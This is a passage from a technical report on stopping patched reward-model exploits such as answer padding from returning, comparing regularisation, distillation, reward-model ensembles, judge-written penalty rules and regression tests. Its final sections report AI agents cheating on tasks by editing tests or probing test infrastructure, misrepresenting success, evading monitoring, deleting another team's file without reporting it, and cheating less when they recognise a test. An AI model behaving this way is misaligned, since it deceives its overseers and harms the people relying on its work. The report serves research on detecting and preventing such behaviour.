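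L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new comparisons. For each weight i, θᵢ is its current value and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the previous training. Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered to the old predictions, and so determines how strongly the penalty holds it near θ*ᵢ. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ keeps the important weights almost fixed.

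F is the Fisher information, which the developer estimates by averaging the squared gradient of the log-likelihood over old examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found 200 examples sufficient for small image classifiers. For a reward model, 200 random comparisons might include only one or two from a rare patch, so it would make sense to estimate F partly on the patch itself, which the developer has to do before deleting it. If none of the comparisons differ in padding, F for the padding weight is zero in the simplified model, and the penalty does nothing to keep that weight near its old value.

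A strong penalty can also get a weak spring. In the simplified model, the value of F for the padding weight is

F = qσ(w)(1 − σ(w)),

where q is the share of comparisons that differ in padding. With q at 1, F is about 0.105 when w is −2 but only 0.007 when w is −5. The more confident the reward model is that padded answers lose, the less the spring resists change. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies the same general problem, that vanishing gradients lead EWC to underestimate how important weights are. It also finds that a variant called Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which measures how sensitive a network's output is to each weight, has the opposite fault and restricts irrelevant weights.

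EWC was originally derived for only two tasks, and later work has questioned whether its penalty suits longer sequences, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021). *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes two extensions. The developer can store a separate set of old weights and F values for every round, or keep only the last weights and a running estimate of F. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, one set of weights and F values takes about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while 4,000 stored comparisons take about 20 megabytes at roughly five kilobytes each.

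EWC has nevertheless worked fairly well in language models. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), it prevented about two thirds of the forgetting seen in unprotected fine-tuning, while MAS prevented about half. Both left the models' ability to learn new tasks about the same.

### Matching the old model's scores

Distillation preserves what the old reward model outputs and lets the weights change freely. The developer freezes a copy of it, gives both models the same pairs of answers, and trains the new one to reproduce the old one's score differences:

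L_new + μ · average of (Δ_new − Δ_old)².

Δ is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and μ sets how strongly the new model is trained to match the old one. If the old model scores a padded answer 2 points below a concise one and the new model scores it 0.5 points above, the error is 2.5 points and training pushes the new model towards the old penalty.

This method also works with a reinitialised reward model, and nobody has to label the pairs. But in some pairs the two answers must differ in padding, because scores on concise answers may contain little information about the old penalty. The developer could get padded answers from an old policy or ask a language model to write them. For a model that only scores text, this serves the same purpose as Robins's pseudorehearsal, but with more relevant inputs than random ones.

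Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the same principle on models that can generate their own old data. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated earlier. This almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another developer's training data worked equally well when they trained the model to match the old model's full predictions on it. Training on that text without matching the predictions caused more forgetting than using no protection.

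For reward models, this suggests that matching the old scores on substitute pairs may be safer than training on another developer's preference labels. The old score difference also gives more information than a single label. A difference of −2 corresponds to a 12% chance that a rater prefers the padded answer, while a single label records only which answer one rater chose.

Marek and colleagues found a limit that applies to both rehearsal and distillation. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens could not get much better at Spanish without getting worse at English, however they adjusted the penalty, although a model of the same size with much less pretraining could. Reward models for chatbots are far larger, and a single penalty on padding should need little capacity, so this limit is probably a minor concern unless the reward model is very small.

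Distillation also copies the old reward model's errors. If that model overrates flattery, training the new one to match its scores on pairs that differ in flattery will preserve that preference. The developer can avoid some of this by matching the scores only on pairs that test the penalties worth keeping.

### Protecting the policy with CPPO

Continual proximal policy optimisation (CPPO), a method from Zhang and colleagues, mainly protects the policy. It sorts each response by how likely the policy is to generate it and how much reward it receives. Two weights then set how strongly the policy learns from the reward and how strongly training keeps the response's probability near its previous value.

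| Response | Learning from reward | Keeping the old probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Stronger | Stronger |
| Likely, low reward | Stronger | Weaker |
| Unlikely, high reward | Stronger | Weaker |
| Unlikely, low reward | Weaker | Weaker |

After a successful patch, padded answers are unlikely. If the next reward model has lost the penalty, these answers receive high rewards, so CPPO learns from them more strongly and weakens the regularisation that would keep them rare. CPPO's derivation assumes that the old and new reward models give similar scores to answers from the earlier task, which is not true when the penalty is lost. CPPO could therefore speed up the return of padding, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

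They protected the reward model separately with MAS. They first trained the model on about 52,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit relationship posts, and it reached 74.4% accuracy on that subject. After further training on about 40,000 comparisons from other parts of Reddit, its accuracy on relationships fell to 69.7% without MAS and 72.0% with it. Accuracy on the new subjects was about 75% with or without MAS.

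This is some of the most relevant evidence on regularisation, because it concerns a language reward model trained on human preferences. MAS roughly halved the forgetting, much as it did in *From Weights to Features*. But the rounds differed in subject and the experiment measured average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether MAS would preserve a penalty on one particular habit.

### Keeping the old reward models

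A developer can instead keep every old reward model and combine their scores during policy training. The result depends heavily on how. Suppose one of four reward models gives padding −2 and the others, which never trained on the patch, give it +0.5. The mean is

(−2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = −0.125,

while the minimum is −2.

The mean keeps only a sixteenth of the penalty. With five models the mean would be zero, and with six it would be +0.08, so padding would earn a reward again. Under the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that pads 1% of its answers, the best policy would pad about 0.3% of the time with four models and 2.3% with six. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes more generally that averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting one model that scores an answer too highly. Taking the minimum score prevents this as long as at least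 one model doesn't overrate the answer.

Taking the lowest score from all the reward models preserves every patch, but it also preserves every old mistake that lowers a score. Suppose a bad batch of labels in round 1 led the first reward model to take 3 points off any answer containing a table. Even if later models correct the error, the combined score will still be 3 points lower. The problem grows with the number of models. If each one makes independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of four scores is on average about 1.0 point too low, and the lowest of ten about 1.5. Answers on which the models disagree lose the most, so the policy may avoid good answers that are unusual.

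Before taking a minimum, the developer also has to put the scores on a common scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula leaves their zero point arbitrary. Suppose the one model that penalises padding scores everything 3 points higher than the others. It gives a concise answer 3 and a padded one 1, while the others give them 0 and 0.5. The minimum is then 0 for the concise answer and 0.5 for the padded one, so the padded answer scores higher despite the penalty. Subtracting each model's score for a standard answer to the same prompt would fix this example.

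Keeping old reward models adds the most computation during policy training, when every stored model has to score every response. Wolf and colleagues averaged the weights of old reward models partly to avoid this, but in their tests the averaged model did no better than the newest model alone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead reduced computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, and got results similar to those from three separate reward models. But those layers were trained together. If a developer kept an old scoring layer and went on training the shared network, the old layer would receive different inputs and its scores could drift.

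One way around this is to freeze one base network and store a small add-on network for each round, although each add-on would still need its own pass to score a response. In a drawer-closing task, *FLoRA* adapted its reward model with a low-rank add-on, which avoided the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning. However, the newest model may still forget. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, low-rank fine-tuning learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. The advantage of add-ons here is that the earlier versions remain available.

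*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the minimum, in this case over a group of implicit reward models. Neither this paper nor the earlier ensemble studies tested whether an old reward model stopped a patched exploit from returning.

### Choosing between the methods

The table assumes a large language reward model and a patch that the developer can identify.

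| Method | Storage | Computing cost | Privacy | Changed guidelines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal with quotas | A few thousand comparisons | Slightly more reward-model training | Keeps some original text, unless the pairs are synthetic | Relabel or delete single comparisons | Strong against forgetting in general, indirect for patches |
| EWC or MAS | Old weights and an importance value for each | Small | Keeps no text, but weights may retain traces of it | Hard to remove one old judgement | Moderate, with one test on a language reward model |
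| Distillation | The old reward model and some unlabelled pairs | The old model scores pairs during reward-model training | Can use synthetic text | Leave out pairs affected by the change | Good for language models, little for reward models |
| Minimum of old reward models | Every old reward model | Every model scores every response | Keeps no text, but weights may retain traces of it | Drop or retrain a whole model | Some against overoptimisation, none on returning exploits |

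For a developer who still has the patch comparisons, rehearsal with quotas looks best. It needs few resources, it works from any starting point, and people can inspect and correct what it preserves. Distillation is a reasonable substitute if a privacy rule requires the developer to delete the comparisons but lets them keep the reward model. A developer adapting someone else's published reward model can also use distillation, since it requires only the finished model and new pairs of answers. EWC and MAS would be harder for that developer to use, because they have no old comparisons for checking which weights the patch depended on.

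### Whether old comparisons go stale

Wanting data that matches the current policy is a weak reason to delete a patch. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the two answers and the label, not on which policy wrote the answers. If raters would still prefer the concise answer about exercise to the padded one, that comparison is as valid as when they first made it.

Comparisons can still become less useful with age. An early policy's padded answer may also be clumsy or inaccurate, so the reward model might learn to penalise clumsy padding and miss the fluent padding a later policy would write. The developer can update the patch by having the current policy write good concise answers and then pad them, and having raters compare the two versions.

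New labels of this kind can repair a model without any of its original training data, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed with models of small mazes. For ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 labels on randomly chosen cases raised accuracy from 87.6% to 93.2%, and the same number on the model's most uncertain predictions raised it to 97.2%. But uncertainty may be a poor guide to a lost penalty. If several reward models all give padding +0.5, their predictions don't look uncertain, so the developer has to choose the padding pairs deliberately.

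Labels made under abandoned guidelines are a more serious problem, and a quota would give them more influence. It therefore helps to record the guideline version and any known exploit with each comparison. After a guideline change like the earlier one on emojis, the developer can relabel or drop the pairs whose replies differ in emoji use. The other pairs can usually stay.

InternLM2's conditional reward model suggests a way to keep conflicting labels. Its developers gave comparisons from different domains different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), so that one reward model could learn preferences that would otherwise conflict. A developer could similarly mark each comparison with its version of the guidelines and score with the latest version. The reward model might then apply an old padding penalty only under the old guidelines, so patch comparisons that are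 still valid should carry the new marker.

Relabelling usually needs a person. If a rater chose a reply partly for its emojis and partly for its accuracy, a program that simply reversed the label would record a preference for the inaccurate reply.

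## Written penalties and regression tests for known exploits

Rehearsal and distillation keep a penalty inside the reward model, so each retraining could weaken or remove it. A developer can instead write a rule that names the fault to penalize, such as "the answer repeats a point it has already made". The rule stays in place when the preference data changes. During policy training, another language model, the judge, checks every response for the fault, and each response that has it loses a fixed number of points.

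Changing the training data can still make a written penalty too weak. Suppose the penalty takes 0.5 points off padded answers, and retraining moves the reward model's weight on padding from −2 to +0.5. The total goes from −2.5 to zero, so padding no longer lowers the policy's reward. A 2.5-point penalty would have left the total at −2.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of written penalties in a reward for solving a math problem. A response loses 0.3 points if a model flags its reasoning as circular and the response never reaches the exact answer. It loses 0.5 if it doesn't end with an answer in the required format, which a program can check without a judge. The total can't fall below zero, so a circular response that had earned only 0.2 points loses 0.2, and an added formatting fault doesn't lower its score further.

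### How Dynalize writes and deletes rules

In those examples a person wrote the rules in advance. Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues developed for their counselling and story-writing models, has a language model write them during training. The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which they trained for 200 steps. Each step used 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 prompts. The reward for a response was

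r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active rules the response breaks).

The list of rules changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, the active rules, and which responses scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring responses, because the reward model already discourages the others, and describes them as rules. A candidate needs evidence from at least two prompts.
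3. A further check rejects candidates that overlap with an active rule. At most one new rule joins the list each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every response against all the active rules in a single pass.
5. If none of the sampled responses in a step triggers a rule, the system deletes it.

The rule-writing runs in the background, so it doesn't delay policy training. The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100.

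| Task and reward | Best score | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Dynalize peaked higher on both tasks and declined much less afterwards, even though its reward-model scores were lower. The same language model wrote the rules and graded the benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize. But two other models regraded the counselling conversations and gave Dynalize late leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from the original grader.

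The rules reduced the exploits but did not eliminate them. In new counselling conversations, the policy trained on the reward model alone broke an average of more than four of the 20 rules per reply, while the Dynalize policy broke fewer than two.

### A rule that came back

The system added one of the 15 story-writing rules, "Excessive length inflation", at step 25 and again at step 45, so it must have deleted the rule in between. This looks like a patched exploit returning after its penalty lapsed, although here the penalty was in a list of rules and the reward model never changed. None of the 20 counselling rules returned under the same name.

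The two wordings suggest a more mundane explanation. The version of the rule from step 25 described stories of well over 2,000 words that spread across several scenes, "while lower-scored responses in the same group" were more focused. The judge saw one story at a time, so it could not check the comparison. It may therefore have decided that long stories did not match the rule, and the system would then have deleted the rule while the policy was still writing them. The version from step 45 left out the comparison and described stories of 2,500 words or more that continued far past a natural ending.

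A third rule supports the same conclusion. At step 30 the system accepted "Excessive length inflation with plot repetition", which the overlap check should have rejected if the original rule was still active. The original may therefore have lasted less than five steps, which is very little time for the policy to stop writing long stories and then start again. The overlap check could make mistakes, though, so this is only weak evidence. Counting the words in the stories at each step would show, without a judge, whether their length fell and then rose again.

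The counselling rules may contain better examples of exploits returning under new names. Five of them, from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, penalise unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters. Baldo and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the step 162 rule disappeared within a few steps and the rule was retired. A nearly identical rule was then added at step 177. Two rules about needless reassurance, from steps 167 and 182, follow the same pattern. Either these habits came back once nothing penalised them, or the overlap check let through duplicates. If several duplicates were active at once, a response with a single unrequested explanation would have lost half a point under each.

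### Keeping rules dormant

Dynalize deletes a rule when the exploit has become rare, which may only mean that the rule is working. If the deletion check covers all 512 responses in a step, and 1% of responses contain the exploit, the chance that none of the 512 contains it is about 0.6%. Over 100 steps, the chance that this happens at least once and Dynalize deletes the rule is 44%.

Getting the rule back is harder, because the model that writes the rules has to find the exploit under at least two prompts among the 32 responses it checks. If 1% of responses use the exploit, the chance of that is about 4% per check, and even at 5% the chance is 47%. The exploit could become much more common before a new rule stops it.

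A developer could keep such rules dormant instead. The judge would check only a sample of responses against a dormant rule, and would reactivate it if the exploit's rate in the sample rose above, say, 1%. Checking 300 responses every five steps would add about 12% to the 2,560 responses the judge reads in that time. If the exploit returned, the developer could reuse the rule's original wording and would not have to rediscover the exploit.

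Dormant rules could also carry over from one training run to the next. When Baldo and colleagues trained the counselling model on whole conversations instead of single replies, the system rediscovered some of the same faults, including stacked questions and menus of options. Starting with the earlier rules would presumably have suppressed these faults from the first step. Baldo and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge the limitation that Dynalize can act only on exploits that have already appeared.

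### Judge errors and loopholes

A judge can miss an exploit or flag a response that doesn't contain it, and the second mistake is more common when the exploit is rare. Suppose 1% of responses contain the exploit, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 responses, it penalises 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, and misses 10 that contain the exploit.

False alarms affect more responses as the list of rules grows. With 20 active rules and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 18% of faultless responses would lose at least half a point. Random errors mostly add noise to training, but systematic errors can bias the policy's behavior. For example, a judge that mistook safety warnings for padding would train the policy to omit them.

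How often judges err depends on the exploit. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems on which an agent could cheat by editing the tests or hardcoding the expected outputs. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting the clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants exploits in coding tasks whose use the tests can detect automatically. Padding is harder to detect than these exploits, because a long answer may be long for good reason.

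A rule can also be too narrow. Under Dynalize, replies that opened with "Okay" spread just as they had without it, until a rule explicitly covering those openings took effect. A policy might then open with "Right" or "Sure" instead. But a rule broad enough to cover every friendly opening would penalise some that patients find helpful.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and tested whether written prohibitions in the prompt reduced cheating. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but much of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more when told not to. These models weren't being trained against the prohibitions. A policy that is trained against them has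 more opportunity to learn where the gaps are, because it earns reward for each one it finds.

### Testing the reward model before using it

Whether the penalty is in a rule or in the reward model, the developer needs to know if it still works. Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. For a reward model, the developer can store pairs like those in the experiment proposed earlier, which differ only in the exploit, and keep a set for each past exploit. For exploit k in round t, let

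gₖ(t) = average of [r(answer without the exploit) − r(answer with it)].

The forgetting score compares this with the best earlier result:

Fₖ(t) = (highest gₖ in any earlier round) − gₖ(t).

The table uses invented numbers for a padding patch from round 2.

| Round | Score difference, g | Forgetting score, F | Answer the reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | – | Concise |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Concise |
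| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Concise |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | Padded |

The forgetting score reveals the problem in round 4, while the reward model still scores concise answers higher and there is time to put the old comparisons back. Each exploit needs its own score, since losing this one penalty would lower an average over 20 exploits by only 0.125 points. The developer should also check whether the new reward model spreads all its scores more widely or narrowly than the last one, since that alone would change g. Dividing g by the typical score gap on ordinary pairs corrects for this.

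The test takes little compute because 100 pairs for each of 20 exploits come to 4,000 answers, fewer than Dynalize's judge reads in eight training steps. If g has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs, 100 pairs would measure its average to within about 0.3 points.

These pairs have to stay out of the training data, or the test will partly measure memorisation. A developer who also replays the patch data in later training should therefore split it, using one part for training and the other for testing. Meta did something similar on a larger scale for Llama 2, holding out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. That works well for tracking general accuracy, but if 1% of the comparisons differed in padding, each batch would supply only about ten for testing the padding exploit.

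### How many responses to check afterwards

After policy training, the developer measures how often the policy uses the exploit. If its true rate is p, the chance that n independent responses contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

With p at 1%, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the developer needs 299 responses.

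| True rate of the exploit | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rates this low occur in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the security benchmark he used, but his own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The method of inspection can therefore matter far more than the number of responses.

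The calculation assumes that the judge catches every case. If it catches only 80%, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the developer needs 373 responses. Several responses to one prompt also provide less information than the same number spread over different prompts. Measuring a change takes many more responses than finding an example. A developer would need about 2,300 responses from each release to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% in one from 2% in the next, at the usual 5% significance level.

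### Tracking exploits from one release to the next

Developers now repeat some behavioural tests under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests called Respecting Warnings and Broken Search Tool. The update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), includes both again, along with one called Blocker Deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) repeats Blocker Deception.

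A bad test result can stop a release. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions taken. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Anthropic also compares each model with the one before. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. These evaluations test resistance to misuse and do not cover reward exploits.

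On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which independently tests new releases. The tests are private to keep them out of training data. The tracker's reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cawley (2026) cited the tracker's figures in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, published by TechRadar on 6 December, and reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

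*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. That looks like progress, though the three Google models may not be equivalent versions.

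An average of 0.8% could also mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, so a developer tracking one exploit needs the rate for that exploit's scenario.

Rates from different tests are not comparable either, so only repeated use of the same test can show a trend. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development.

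Even then, a newer model may be better at recognising the test. In one of peralice's tasks, which offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. So the improvement between the two releases was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

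Anthropic's own audits show a similar trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If a policy pads less when it recognises a test, its measured padding rate could fall from one release to the next while users see no change. Checking samples of real use would help. Measuring the reward model's score differences on stored pairs would also help, because a standard reward model only scores the text it receives and can't adjust its behaviour for a test. Usually only the developer can run that second check.
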